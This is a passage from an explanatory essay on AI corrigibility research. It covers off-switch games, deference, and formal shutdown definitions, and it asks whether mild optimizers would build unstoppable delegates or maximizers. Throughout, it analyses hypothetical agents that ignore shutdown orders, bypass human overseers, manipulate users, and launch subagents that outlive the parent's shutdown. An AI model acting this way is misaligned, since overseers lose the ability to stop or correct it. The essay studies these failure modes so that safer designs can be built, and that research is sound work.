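Milli and colleagues proposed a test for a bad model, in which the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps while it checks whether its model predicts the human's orders. If the model predicts badly, the robot obeys from then on. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. It predicts every order perfectly and passes the test, but then always performs the bad action, so it will never shut down if shutting down was the good action.

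The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as being over whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown order is a feature or a bug. It could be either, depending on whether the human or the robot is mistaken. But people mostly need an off switch when something in the robot has gone wrong, which is when its judgement about whether to obey is least reliable.

### Longer games and costly questions

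*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that small, realistic changes to the game can also lead a robot with no errors to ignore the human. The first change is to let the game last 100 rounds. The robot proposes an action in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot concludes that this action is bad, but it has another one to suggest. If the second action is worth +10 or −10 per round, with the same odds as before, the robot expects to gain 594 units by staying on and asking about it. So it ignores the order and does nothing for the rest of the round.

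Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which tells the robot to drop the action but stay on. A rational human who could say "wait" but chooses shutdown must think that none of the robot's other actions is worth trying either, so the robot has no reason to disobey.

A longer game also makes human mistakes more likely, since a plan with many steps is harder to judge than a single action. The robot could ask only about small, simple steps, but a commenter on the post doubted that this would be safe, because people asked to approve individual bits sent over the internet wouldn't know what they were approving.

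Asking about every step also takes up the human's time. In the original example, the robot gains 4 units by asking, so it asks unless the interruption loses more than that. The robot that is 99% sure stops asking once the loss exceeds 0.1 units. Freedman and Gleave point out that people might prefer this, because a household robot that asked permission to pick up each mug would be useless. A robot that doesn't ask may still obey if someone tells it to stop.

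They also note that their disobedient robots mostly paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had just rejected. This is some comfort if the robot's model is right. Gleave gives an example of a wrong model, in which an AI is convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user begs for chocolate, the AI decides that he is embarrassed by his plain tastes and brings vanilla.

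### When the human can't see what the robot sees

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human who wants the same result as the robot. In one example, the human wants to delete some files, and the robot has code that might do it. She knows her operating system's version, and the robot knows which version the code is for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth in each case.

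| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. She blocks it on version 1.0, where running it would yield −1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where running it would yield 2, so the average result is 1. They do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. When it waits, she knows the code is modern and can make the right choice, which raises the average to 1.75.

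Garber and colleagues show that the robot can defer less when the human knows more. In a second version of the game, the operating system could be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code could be type A or type B.

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human can see only the first digit of the version number, and then that she can see all of it. With these payoffs, the robot's two main strategies have these average results.

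| What the robot does | Human sees the first digit | Human sees the full number |
|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Runs type A at once, waits with type B | 0.83 | 1.33 |

When she sees only the first digit, the robot should always wait. When she sees the full number, it should run type A code without asking and wait only for type B. The full number lets her recognize the disastrous combination of type B and version 1.0, but only if she knows that the code is type B, which she can infer from the robot's waiting.

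The robot could also tell the human what it knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if it can tell her everything, always deferring is among its best strategies. If it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing one more can change its best strategy from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. And if the robot already knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer. This last result is discouraging because very capable systems may come close to knowing that much on many questions.

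In these games, the robot bypasses the human because doing so gets better results for her, so it isn't clear that anything has gone wrong. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoffs may not capture everything she cares about, and say they don't know how often such cases arise in practice. A human who sees only that the robot acted without asking also can't tell whether it was helping her or had a faulty model like the one in Carey's example.

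### Can anyone prove that a robot will defer?

Neth has a further objection, which would apply even if people's answers were never misleading. The case for waiting assumes that free information improves decisions on average, which is true only for certain kinds of agent. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it might be misled. An agent that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly may avoid information too. Neth expects advanced agents to have this doubt, since perfect updating takes an impractical amount of computation and any physical system can malfunction.

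Designers could avoid building agents that are especially averse to risk. Neth replies that many people are averse to risk and may want agents that share their attitude. Doubts about updating are harder for designers to remove, though an agent with slight doubts would presumably refuse information only when it had little to gain from it.

He concludes that strong assumptions about the agent allow a proof of deference but may not hold for real agents, while weaker assumptions cover more agents but prove little. A robot that defers in nearly all cases might be good enough for booking hotels, but it might not be for irreversible decisions, where a single failure could be a catastrophe. His example, taken from Russell, is a climate project that permanently turns the sky orange.

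Nayebi avoids relying on uncertainty. In his version of Garber and colleagues' game, he gives the robot his ranked values, with deference at the top, so it has a reason to wait even when it is sure that it knows best. The drawback is that in the first file-deletion game it would presumably always wait, and so average 1 instead of 1.75.

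## Would a deferential agent keep its delegates under human control?

A neutral parent gives no weight to whether people can stop its delegates. A deferential parent has a reason to care, because it is trying to get people what they want and might be wrong about what that is. If its delegate is about to do something harmful, an off switch lets people stop it, and the parent counts that as a gain.

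Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not model an agent that builds another one. They came closest when they said in an aside that their robot could represent all AI systems together. The extension to delegates below is derived from their result, using invented numbers, and is not a published theorem.

### What a switch on the delegate is worth

Suppose the parent plans a job for a delegate, and the job is worth $U$ to the human. As in the off-switch game, she knows whether it would be good for her and the parent doesn't. The parent can add a switch that lets her look at the delegate's plan and stop it before it does anything, and the delegate will obey. Let $k$ be the cost of this oversight, including her time and any delay. If the parent expects the job to do more good than harm, it expects $E[U]$ without the switch and $E[\max(U,0)] - k$ with it. So it adds the switch when

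$$E[\max(U,0)] - E[U] > k$$

The left-hand side is the average harm that the switch prevents. As with the robot's own switch, if oversight has no drawbacks and the human never makes mistakes, the parent has some reason to add the switch unless the parent is certain that the job is good.

Now suppose the job is worth either +10 or −10 and oversight costs 0.5.

| Parent's confidence that the job is good | Without a switch | With a switch |
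|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

At 60% confidence, the switch prevents 4 units of harm on average, well above the 0.5 needed to justify including it. At 99%, it prevents only 0.1, so the parent leaves it out. Including the switch and leaving it out are equally good at 95%. If the human also makes the wrong choice 3% of the time, the break-even point falls to 92%. Benavoli and colleagues make a similar point about a robot's own switch in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), where the robot's best strategy depends on the cost of sending the human a message.

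Larger stakes strengthen this reason. If the job is worth +100 or −100 and oversight still lowers the payoff by 0.5, the parent that is 99% sure expects 98 without the switch and 98.5 with it, so it adds the switch. By contrast, a parent that valued inheritance at a fixed 3 units would give the property up when the job was large enough.

In the building example, a copy yields 16 units and an unrestricted delegate yields 18 − *c*. Suppose a deferential parent might have misunderstood the job. If it has, the human stops the copy, which then yields 0, but she can't stop the unrestricted delegate, which does 18 units of harm. Even if *c* is zero, the parent therefore builds the unrestricted delegate only if it is more than 90% sure that it has understood the job.

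The nearest published argument concerns a different design. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes an agent with two internal members, one that cares about the case where people press the shutdown button and one that cares about the case where they don't. Until the agent knows which case it is in, each member can veto anything it expects to be worse than a default action. The agent would presumably not create a child that pursued only the goal for the unpressed case, because the other member would veto it. This argument also favors keeping options open, but it relies on the veto rather than on doubt about what people want, so it wouldn't weaken if the agent became confident about what they want. The agent could still create a child that pursued only the goal for the pressed case, if that child somehow did no worse on the other goal.

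### What the human can see

The derivation assumes that the human can judge the delegate's work as well as the parent's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she can usually observe the robot and learn something about what it will do next, and they leave cases where she has less information to future work. A delegate is harder to observe. In the coding tools described earlier, a subagent returns its results to the main agent, so the human may see only the main agent's summary.

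Suppose she lets every good job through but catches only a share $d$ of the bad ones. For the parent that is 60% sure, the switch is then worth its cost of 0.5 when $d$ is above one in eight. For a parent that is 90% sure, $d$ must be above one half. The switch is worth less if she can use it only after the delegate has started. If a quarter of the harm happens before she notices, then at 60% confidence even a perfect judge prevents only 3 units of harm instead of 4.

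The parent can arrange to see more of what the delegate does, for example by having it keep a readable log or report to her directly. At 60% confidence, raising her detection rate from 50% to 90% is worth 1.6 units, so she would give up to that much for it. At 99% confidence, the same improvement is worth 0.04 units. An unsure parent therefore has reason to make her delegates easy to inspect as well as easy to stop, and both reasons weaken as she becomes more confident.

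### Many delegates and one overseer

A parent that splits a job among many delegates may find that no single switch prevents enough harm to justify overseeing it. Suppose the parent uses twenty delegates and is 60% sure that each one's work is worth +0.5 rather than −0.5. A switch on any one delegate prevents 0.2 units of harm on average, but overseeing it reduces the total value by 0.5.

The parent could instead give the human a single switch for the whole group, which would reduce the job's value by 0.5 units in total. This is worthwhile if one misunderstanding would spoil all twenty parts, because the switch then prevents 4 units of harm, as it did for the undivided job. But if each part can go wrong independently, the good parts usually outweigh the bad ones, so the human would seldom want to stop the whole group. The shared switch then prevents only about 0.2 units of harm, and the parent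 leaves out both kinds of switch, although it expects about eight of its twenty delegates to be doing harm.

Asking in advance can take less effort than watching each delegate. Suppose the parent is 99% sure of a design and wants to build a hundred delegates from it, each with a job worth +10 or −10. If the design is wrong, all hundred do harm. Asking the human about the design once, before building any of them, prevents 10 units of harm on average, which outweighs the 0.5 units lost by asking. So a parent that is too confident to put a switch on one delegate may still ask permission before it builds a hundred. But the human's approval does not help her if the delegates later turn out to be faulty and she can't stop them.

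### Who holds the switch?

The parent may prefer to control the delegate's off switch itself, because it is probably faster than a person and knows more about what the delegate is doing. But it can't catch its own misunderstanding of what the human wants.

Suppose the 40% chance of a bad job has two parts: a 30% chance that the delegate gets the job wrong in a way the parent would notice, and a 10% chance that the parent has misunderstood the human. If the parent has a switch that it can use without any loss, it expects 6 − 1 = 5 units. Giving the human a switch as well raises this to 5.5. Her switch adds only 0.5 units, compared with 3.5 if the parent had no switch. If the chance of a misunderstanding were below 5%, the parent would not give her one.

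People could then shut down the parent while the delegate kept running, with nobody able to stop it. Armstrong worried about this in *The subagent problem is really hard*. Some descriptions of the shutdown problem exclude this case by definition. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, for example, supposes that an AI told to shut down would also shut down its tools and "children", which an ordinary off switch on the parent would not do.

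A deferential parent has a reason to avoid leaving a delegate running after its own shutdown. If the human shuts the parent down because it has misunderstood her, the delegate has probably inherited the same misunderstanding. A parent that gets some warning would therefore prefer to stop its delegates first. It could also build delegates that stop by themselves unless it renews their permission every hour. This would work even if someone cut the parent's power. In the example, such a timer prevents up to 1 unit of harm on average, so the parent would give up less than that to include it. The neutral parent in an earlier example would have given up 60 units to build a delegate that outlasted it.

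People don't always want the timer, however. They might shut down a parent because it has finished its work, and want the delegates that maintain a bridge or a website to keep running. A parent that expects this will leave the timer out. If it is wrong about why people will shut it down, they will have no way to stop its delegates.

### A delegate with a fixed goal

A deferential delegate has to keep track of several theories about what people want and use them to interpret orders. It may be simpler for the parent to write down its current best guess and build a delegate that maximizes that. Such a delegate has no reason of its own to leave its off switch alone, because its goal is fixed and someone reaching for the switch gives it no information about that goal. The parent would have to add a switch that the delegate couldn't get around, such as the small shutdown module that Carey recommends.

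Without such a switch, the parent that is 60% sure values the fixed-goal delegate at 2 units and a deferential delegate with human oversight at 5.5, so it would put up to 3.5 units of extra effort into making its delegate deferential. At 99% confidence, the parent values the fixed-goal delegate at 9.8 units and the deferential one at 9.4, so it chooses the fixed goal even if both take the same effort to build.

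This gives MIRI's objection about *updated deference* a further consequence. An agent that has learned enough to stop deferring can still change its mind later, if it allowed for other theories and new evidence turns up. But a delegate given the agent's conclusions as a fixed goal can't. The parent therefore has a reason to put off building the delegate if it expects to learn more soon, but not if it thinks it has learned everything useful.

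All of these figures depend on the parent's own confidence, which may be wrong. Suppose the parent believes it is 99% likely to be right, but parents like it are right only 60% of the time. The parent leaves out the switch, and people get 2 units on average instead of 5.5. Neth's doubts about whether agents will learn what people want apply here too, so designers can't assume that the parent will be highly confident only when it should be. If the parent has already built the delegates, it is too late to fix the problem by correcting the parent.

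People may also want to keep control for its own sake, and a deferential parent that knows this will take it into account. If the human values having a working switch at 1 unit, whatever the delegate does, the parent that is 99% sure expects 10.4 units with the switch and 9.8 without it. This seems to be the best hope of getting a confident deferential parent to let people stop its delegates. But her control then depends on whether the parent has correctly learned how much she values it.

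### A definition of shutdown that includes delegates

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) presents a formal model in which human control covers delegates from the start. The AI makes an early decision, a human then asks it to shut down or lets it continue, and the AI later decides whether to obey. In the paper's main example, a chatbot that tries to maximize the time people spend with it can first manipulate a user into staying. If the user tells it to stop anyway, it can open a new chat window and continue.

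In this model, shutdown happens only if the AI system and any subagents have stopped. Carey and Everitt keep shutdown separate from the AI's later decision because an AI that wants to obey may be unable to if its early decision created subagents that won't stop.

Carey and Everitt define a property called *shutdown instructability*, which has three conditions. *Obedience* requires everything to shut down when the human asks. *Vigilance* requires the AI to make sure that she asks whenever she has reason to, given what she knows, so it can't deceive her. *Caution* requires that shutting the system down would not leave her worse off than a neutral baseline. They prove that an AI that meets all three does her no harm on average.

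The obedience condition is the one that rules out unstoppable delegates. Let $H = 0$ mean that the human asks for shutdown and $S = 0$ mean that the system and its subagents have stopped. Obedience is then

$$P(S = 0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)) = 1$$

The term $\mathrm{do}(H=0)$ means that the request happens regardless of what would normally cause it. This matters when a parent has an unstoppable delegate that works so well that nobody ever wants to stop it. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker form of obedience, which requires only that the AI never disobey a request people actually make. The parent meets this weaker requirement because nobody makes a request, but it fails the full condition because the delegate would have kept running if somebody had.

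Caution also matters for delegates. A parent could hand an electricity network over to delegates that stop the moment anyone asks. These delegates would be obedient, but people might not dare to stop them, because doing so would cause a blackout.

The conditions describe how an AI must behave but don't give it a motive to behave that way. Carey and Everitt prove a more limited result for agents that try to maximize the human's utility, as in the off-switch game. Such an agent shuts down whenever it should if it has learned the human's values, it knows what she has observed, and she never asks for shutdown unnecessarily. It must also be able to cause shutdown by choosing to. A parent that has built an unstoppable delegate can't do that, so the result applies only to a parent that has kept its delegates stoppable, and doesn't show that a deferential parent would do this.

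The switch derivation suggests that a confident deferential agent often wouldn't keep its delegates under human control. The parent that is 99% sure leaves out the switch because it expects this to be better for the human, but it still violates obedience. Carey and Everitt use a test called *non-obstruction* to explain why this is a problem. An AI passes if people would still do at least as well as under shutdown after a change in their wishes. They prove that an AI passes for every change that leaves the human vigilant only if it satisfies both obedience and vigilance. A delegate that serves people's present wishes perfectly but can't be stopped fails the test as soon as they want something else.

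They also analyse Taylor's *causal indifference*, a method that does discourage unstoppable delegates. The agent scores each plan twice, once as if people will certainly ask for shutdown and once as if they certainly won't, and adds the scores. In the earlier example of construction machinery, the totals are 9.9 + 0 = 9.9 for the stoppable version and 10 − 50 = −40 for the unstoppable one, so this agent includes the stopping mechanism that the utility-indifferent agent left out. The method doesn't require the agent to be unsure of anything, but it gives the agent no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

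Carey and Everitt propose letting the agent pursue its task only in ways that meet all three conditions. Since the conditions are absolute, the agent would not leave out the switch, however confident it was. Nayebi also relies on fixed priorities when he extends his guarantee to agents that create other agents.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance and caution are defined in terms of what is really good for the human. Designers who could write that down would have much less need for an off switch. Obedience doesn't have this problem, though the agent would need to understand what it means to stop everything it has set running. Carey and Everitt say that researchers have given limited attention to the definition of shutdown.

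### Do deferential agents still defer in a group?

If a deferential parent copies itself, each copy would wait for the human when working alone, but the copies may not wait when they work together. Two papers extend the off-switch game to several existing agents, but neither models one agent building another.

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study two agents that can each choose one of two actions or let a human choose for them. The agents are unsure which of two games they are playing, and so which actions lead to which payoffs. They are also unsure how likely the human is to choose well. The researchers call the system corrigible if the only *Nash equilibrium* (an outcome where neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice) is for both agents to let the human choose.

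When the agents can't interfere with each other, the results resemble those for one robot. For example, two industrial robots choosing which resource to process both ask the human if they are uncertain enough and she is reliable enough. This pattern may not hold if the agents' interests might conflict. An agent with certain beliefs then becomes more willing to ask as the human becomes less rational.

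Dable-Heath and colleagues also model an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker. If the human is perfectly rational and wants what the defender wants, any relevant uncertainty gives the defender a reason to ask her. If she answers at random, the defender never has more reason to ask than to act alone. They expect agents to ask less in larger systems, because each agent will learn less from the human's answer. They also point out that agents would hardly be autonomous if they asked about every action, which is the same problem as the burden of oversight in the delegate examples.

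Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask directly whether agents that defer when alone also defer as a group. Each agent can act, wait for the human or switch itself off. They choose at the same time and can't communicate. All of them get the same payoff as the human but may disagree about what it will be. The human tends to choose the better option but makes mistakes, and a number $\beta$ measures how error-prone she is. If an agent's belief about its action follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it waits when alone if

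$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

In their main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone, and the other agent's campaign to be worth −0.48 if that one runs alone. If both run, they share one budget, and the result is a weighted average of the two values. With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ both set to 1, an agent on its own waits if the mean is within 0.5 of zero, so each of these agents would wait if it were the only one. The table shows what the first agent expects from each combination of choices.

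| First agent | Second agent launches | Second agent asks | Second agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Asks | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scraps its campaign | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

Asking the manager is the first agent's best choice only if the second agent scraps its own campaign. Otherwise, asking gives the manager a chance to run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money, so the first agent launches without asking. The second agent has a similar reason to launch without asking. If neither agent randomizes, the only stable outcome is that both do so.

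Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values. In that case, any number of agents that would each wait alone will also wait together. But even a small departure from additive values can break the result. Suppose each agent expects its own action to be worth 0.4, and the two actions are worth an extra 0.15 if both happen. If one agent acts, the other's action is worth 0.55 on average, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it acts too.

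This second example doesn't require the agents to disagree, so it could apply to copies that have all of their parent's beliefs. A parent usually splits up a job because the parts contribute to one result, so it would be surprising if the values of the parts simply added up. So even if every delegate inherits deference, the group may not stay under human control.

The failure may occur less easily in practice than in these two examples, where the agents are close to the point at which they would act even when alone, and the human is unreliable. With $\beta$ set to 1, she blocks an action worth 1 unit about 27% of the time. If she never made mistakes, waiting would always be at least as good as acting, whatever the other agents did. Agrawal and colleagues say they found similar failures for many other ways of combining the agents' actions, but they leave those results to a longer version of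 the paper.

They also leave hierarchies and agents that move in turn to future work. Building delegates involves both, because the parent moves first and can choose what its delegates believe and how to divide up the job. A deferential parent that foresaw the problem could have its delegates submit one joint plan to the human instead of asking separately. As with a switch, it would have a reason to do this when the harm she is likely to prevent outweighs what is lost by asking her.

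## Would a quantilizer or a satisficer build a maximizer?

Neutrality and deference are about whether people can stop an agent, whereas mild optimization limits how hard the agent tries, to reduce the damage when its goal leaves out something people care about. MIRI gives the example of a maximizer told to make money on the stock market, which has no regard for whether it causes a crash. An agent that settled for a good result would be less likely to find the strange plan that makes the most money and does the most damage. But it could also hand the job to a maximizer, and doing so might take only one action and little effort.

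### How a quantilizer chooses

The base distribution of Taylor's quantilizer gives every available action a probability, which might reflect how likely a person would be to take it. Given a fraction *q*, the agent chooses in three steps:

1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. It goes down the ranking from the top until the base probabilities add up to *q*. If the last action would take the total past *q*, only part of its probability counts.
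3. It draws one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If *q* is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards zero, the agent comes closer to always taking the best action that the base distribution allows.

In the building example, let *c* be 1. The unrestricted delegate then yields 17 units, the copy 16 and working alone 10. Suppose the base distribution gives working alone a probability of 90%, copying 9.9% and building the unrestricted delegate 0.1%. These probabilities, like the yields, are invented.

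| *q* | Works alone | Copies itself | Builds unrestricted delegate | Average yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 10.6 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 16.0 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 16.1 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 17.0 |

Reducing *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 adds less than 0.1 units to the average yield but makes the unrestricted delegate ten times as likely.

A quantilizer can also build the delegate when a maximizer wouldn't. If *c* is 3, the delegate yields 15 units and ranks below the copy, so a maximizer always copies itself. But the top 10% of the base distribution still includes the delegate, so a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 builds it 1% of the time.

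### How likely can a launch become?

Each action in the top fraction ends up with its base probability divided by *q*. The action at the cutoff may get less, and those below it get nothing. Write $\gamma(S)$ for the base probability of a set of actions $S$, and $Q(S)$ for the probability that the quantilizer picks something from that set. Adding up the actions in the set gives

$$Q(S) \le \frac{\gamma(S)}{q}$$

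This bound doesn't depend on the utility function, so it holds even if the designers got the goal badly wrong. MIRI reports that, by the same reasoning, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and one with a *q* of 0.01 at most 100 times as much. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that a method that never makes any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution can't have higher expected utility than the quantilizer.

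The bound applies to the set of actions that launch an unrestricted optimizer, meaning a program that searches for the highest-scoring plan and carries it out. If, for example, the base probability of a launch is one in a million and *q* is 0.01, the chance of a launch is at most one in 10,000 per decision. MIRI answers the objection that a mild agent might build a maximizer in this way. A quantilizer that considers such delegation "bizarre" will avoid it, even if the maximizer would score higher.

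A chance of one in 10,000 per decision adds up, because an agent may make thousands of decisions. Over 5,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one launch could be as high as 39%, compared with about 0.5% for an agent that drew directly from the base distribution. A single launch could be enough to cause trouble, because the optimizer keeps running regardless of what the quantilizer draws next.

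The base rate may also be much higher than one in a million. Engineers often start optimizers to schedule deliveries or tune a model. If the base distribution is modeled on engineers who do this once in 200 decisions, the bound is 50% per decision when *q* is 0.01. When *q* is 0.005, the bound is 100% and no longer limits the probability.

Most of these optimizers are harmless, so the bound for the dangerous ones is lower. If one launch in a thousand is dangerous, the base probability is one in 200,000 and the bound is one in 2,000. However, the dangerous ones will probably rank higher, because a powerful optimizer with few limits on what it may do is likely to get more done than a narrow one. An action that always ranks near the top will be as likely as the bound allows. The unrestricted delegate is exactly at its bound in every row of the table above.

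### Where would the base distribution come from?

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that nobody knows how to write down a distribution of actions that is safe to sample from many times. The natural substitute is a model trained on human text and prompted to describe how a good and capable person would do the task. A commenter on *Explained simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, describes building one by sampling from a trusted language model, scoring the samples with a reward model, and rejecting everything below a chosen percentile. Drawing *N* samples and taking the best is simpler and almost as good.

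The simpler method, taking the best of *N* samples, has a similar bound. It can pick a launch only if at least one of the samples is a launch, so the chance of picking one is at most *N* times a launch's base probability. With 100 samples, the bound is the same as with a *q* of 0.01.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that selecting outputs this way probably adds little to the underlying model. With a *q* of 0.01, it takes about 100 samples to get one usable output. Selection also makes the model more dangerous as it makes it more powerful, because better outputs tend to be further from what ordinary people would do. Some might be what a deceptive AI would write while pretending to be a brilliant biologist. A commenter replies that this trade-off probably matters less than the risk that the training data were never safe.

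That risk seems especially relevant to delegates. A model trained on records of recent coding agents would presumably assign a high base probability to starting another agent, because those agents do it routinely.

### Avoiding the unusual rather than the unsafe

A quantilizer tends to avoid actions that are rare in its base distribution, whether or not they are safe. Few engineers have launched a quantilizer, so building a delegate like itself could be just as rare in that distribution as building a dangerous optimizer. In the table, the copy was the most likely choice at *q* = 0.1 because its base probability was 99 times that of the unrestricted delegate. If both had a base probability of 0.1%, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01 would build each of them 10% of the time and work alone the other 80%.

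Designers could try to remove launches from the base distribution. An action with a base probability of zero can never be chosen, however small *q* is. But the designers would have to recognize every launch, which brings back Armstrong's problem of defining a subagent. Suppose engineers launch optimizers once in 200 decisions and a filter catches 99% of these launches. With a *q* of 0.01, the chance of a launch is then at most 0.5% per decision, and the chance of at least one launch could pass 50% after about 140 decisions.

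Even a delegate that is also a quantilizer may be less mild than its parent. Suppose it learns its base distribution by imitating its parent's actions instead of people's, and every generation uses a *q* of 0.01. Each generation can then make an action up to 100 times as likely, so an action that people take one time in a million can have a probability of up to one in 10,000 for the parent, one in 100 for the delegate, and 100% for the delegate's own delegate.

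A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes making a model more capable in a similar way, by adding its outputs to its training data so that its standard for fairly good research gradually rises. The reply is that this might be better than asking for superhuman work directly, but that a gradual path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

### Single actions and whole plans

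A launch could also take several ordinary steps instead of a single action, such as renting computing power, writing a training script and giving the resulting program access to the internet. Suppose engineers take each of these steps once in 100 decisions, and the steps are independent, so they take all three in a row one time in a million. If a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01 chooses one step at a time, the bound on the probability of each step is 100%, so it could take all three every time.

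If it instead drew a whole plan from the top 1% of plans, its chance of choosing all three steps would be at most one in 10,000. But there are too many plans to compare. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, from SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximize, notes that the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations an agent might face. Any method that has to examine a large share of them soon becomes impractical.

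If an agent samples a hundred plans and takes the best, it selects only once for the whole job. An agent that selects at every step can reach a much better result, and it can also put together a sequence of steps that no engineer would have followed.

### Optimization inside the delegate

A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01 selects about as strongly as someone who picks the best of 100 options. An optimizer that it launches might compare a billion options. The quantilizer's *q* does not limit this extra selection, because the quantilizer itself took only one action, which was to run a program.

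This doesn't break Taylor's guarantee. Any harm the optimizer does counts as harm from launching it, and the base distribution includes some launches too. The quantilizer is still at most 100 times as harmful on average as an agent that draws directly from the base distribution. But if launches are common in the base distribution, that agent may already be very dangerous.

The base distribution may also come from people who acted more carefully than the quantilizer will. An engineer who launches an optimizer usually monitors it and stops it if something looks wrong. A quantilizer that chooses one step at a time could copy the launch but skip the monitoring, which takes effort and may add little to its score.

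*Mild optimization*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a quantilizer that would account for the delegate's optimization. This quantilizer starts from the outcomes that might occur if it did nothing and tries to bring about one in, say, the top 1%, without aiming for any particular outcome in that range.

Arbital explains this as a form of caution. The agent behaves as if an adversary could make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, as long as things wouldn't be too bad on average if the agent did nothing. An outcome that is very unlikely if the agent does nothing barely affects that average, so the adversary can make it terrible. The agent therefore avoids steering hard towards any unlikely outcome, even one that looks excellent.

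If the agent applies this limit to outcomes, the limit covers outcomes its delegate causes as well as those it causes itself. A maximizer that forced the world into a one-in-a-billion state would exceed the limit, even if launching it was an ordinary action. This supports Arbital's claim that a quantilizer isn't "just as happy" to build a more powerful optimizer.

But such an agent would often be less useful. If *q* is 0.01, it can make no outcome more than 100 times as likely as it would be under inaction. If scientists had a one-in-10,000 chance of curing a disease this year without the agent's help, the agent could raise that to 1% at most. Arbital makes a similar objection, that the agent would try to fall short of good long-run outcomes that were very improbable to begin with. The agent would also have to predict what its delegate will do, which may be hard if the delegate is the better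 planner.

### Why a satisficer may accept a maximizer

Suppose a satisficer in the building example has a threshold of 15 units. Working alone yields 10, which is too few, and the copy yields 16, which is enough. The unrestricted delegate yields 18 − *c*, which is also enough if *c* is at most 3. In that case, the threshold doesn't determine which of the two the satisficer builds.

The choice then depends on how the satisficer breaks ties. If it picks at random, it builds the unrestricted delegate half the time. If it takes the first acceptable option it finds, the choice depends on its search order. If it prefers the easiest option, it builds the delegate whenever that is easier than copying itself. When *c* is between 2 and 3, a plain maximizer would copy itself, but the satisficer may still build the unrestricted delegate.

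Changing the threshold can add or remove harmless options. If it is 10, the satisficer can also meet it by working alone, which is harmless. If it is 17 and *c* is at most 1, only the unrestricted delegate meets it, so the satisficer has to build that delegate or miss its target. It faces the same choice at a threshold of 15 if its designers have prevented it from copying itself. A demanding threshold can therefore make a satisficer choose as a maximizer would.

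In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong goes further. He considers a self-improving satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose target is 9. It is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. If $U$ is this utility, he argues that in general

$$E[U \mid \text{some agent maximizes } U] \ge E[U \mid \text{some agent satisfices } U]$$

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong argues that, unless other agents penalize an agent for being a maximizer, a satisficer with any plan for reaching its target could turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out the plan. This is easier when the plan is complicated and the change is simple. He concludes that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximizers unless designers can forbid every version of this self-modification.

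The argument shows that becoming a maximizer is often acceptable to a satisficer, but not that the satisficer prefers it. One commenter asked why a satisficer that was already going to reach its target would change. Armstrong answered that the agent would reach the target by becoming a maximizer, but might not if it remained a satisficer. That gives the agent a reason to change only when it would otherwise fall short.

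Another commenter gave an example where a satisficer would. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, she is offered 9 but can turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and average 9. To reach her target, Sally has to become a maximizer or, if she can't change herself, send one to play for her.

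But Sally doesn't need a maximizer. A satisficer with a target of 10 would also turn down the first offer, and so would she if she planned before the toss and kept to the plan. The example still shows that a satisficer may need a delegate with a higher target than its own.

Other comments discuss delegates more directly. One says the real problem is a "maximising resource-gathering minion", because building one is often a simple and effective way to reach a target. The satisficer may then be satisfied while the minion keeps running unsupervised. Another points out that a satisficer unable to edit its own code could instead build a maximizer, or a self-copying paperclip machine that is far from being a maximizer but still extremely dangerous.

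### Mildness that doesn't last

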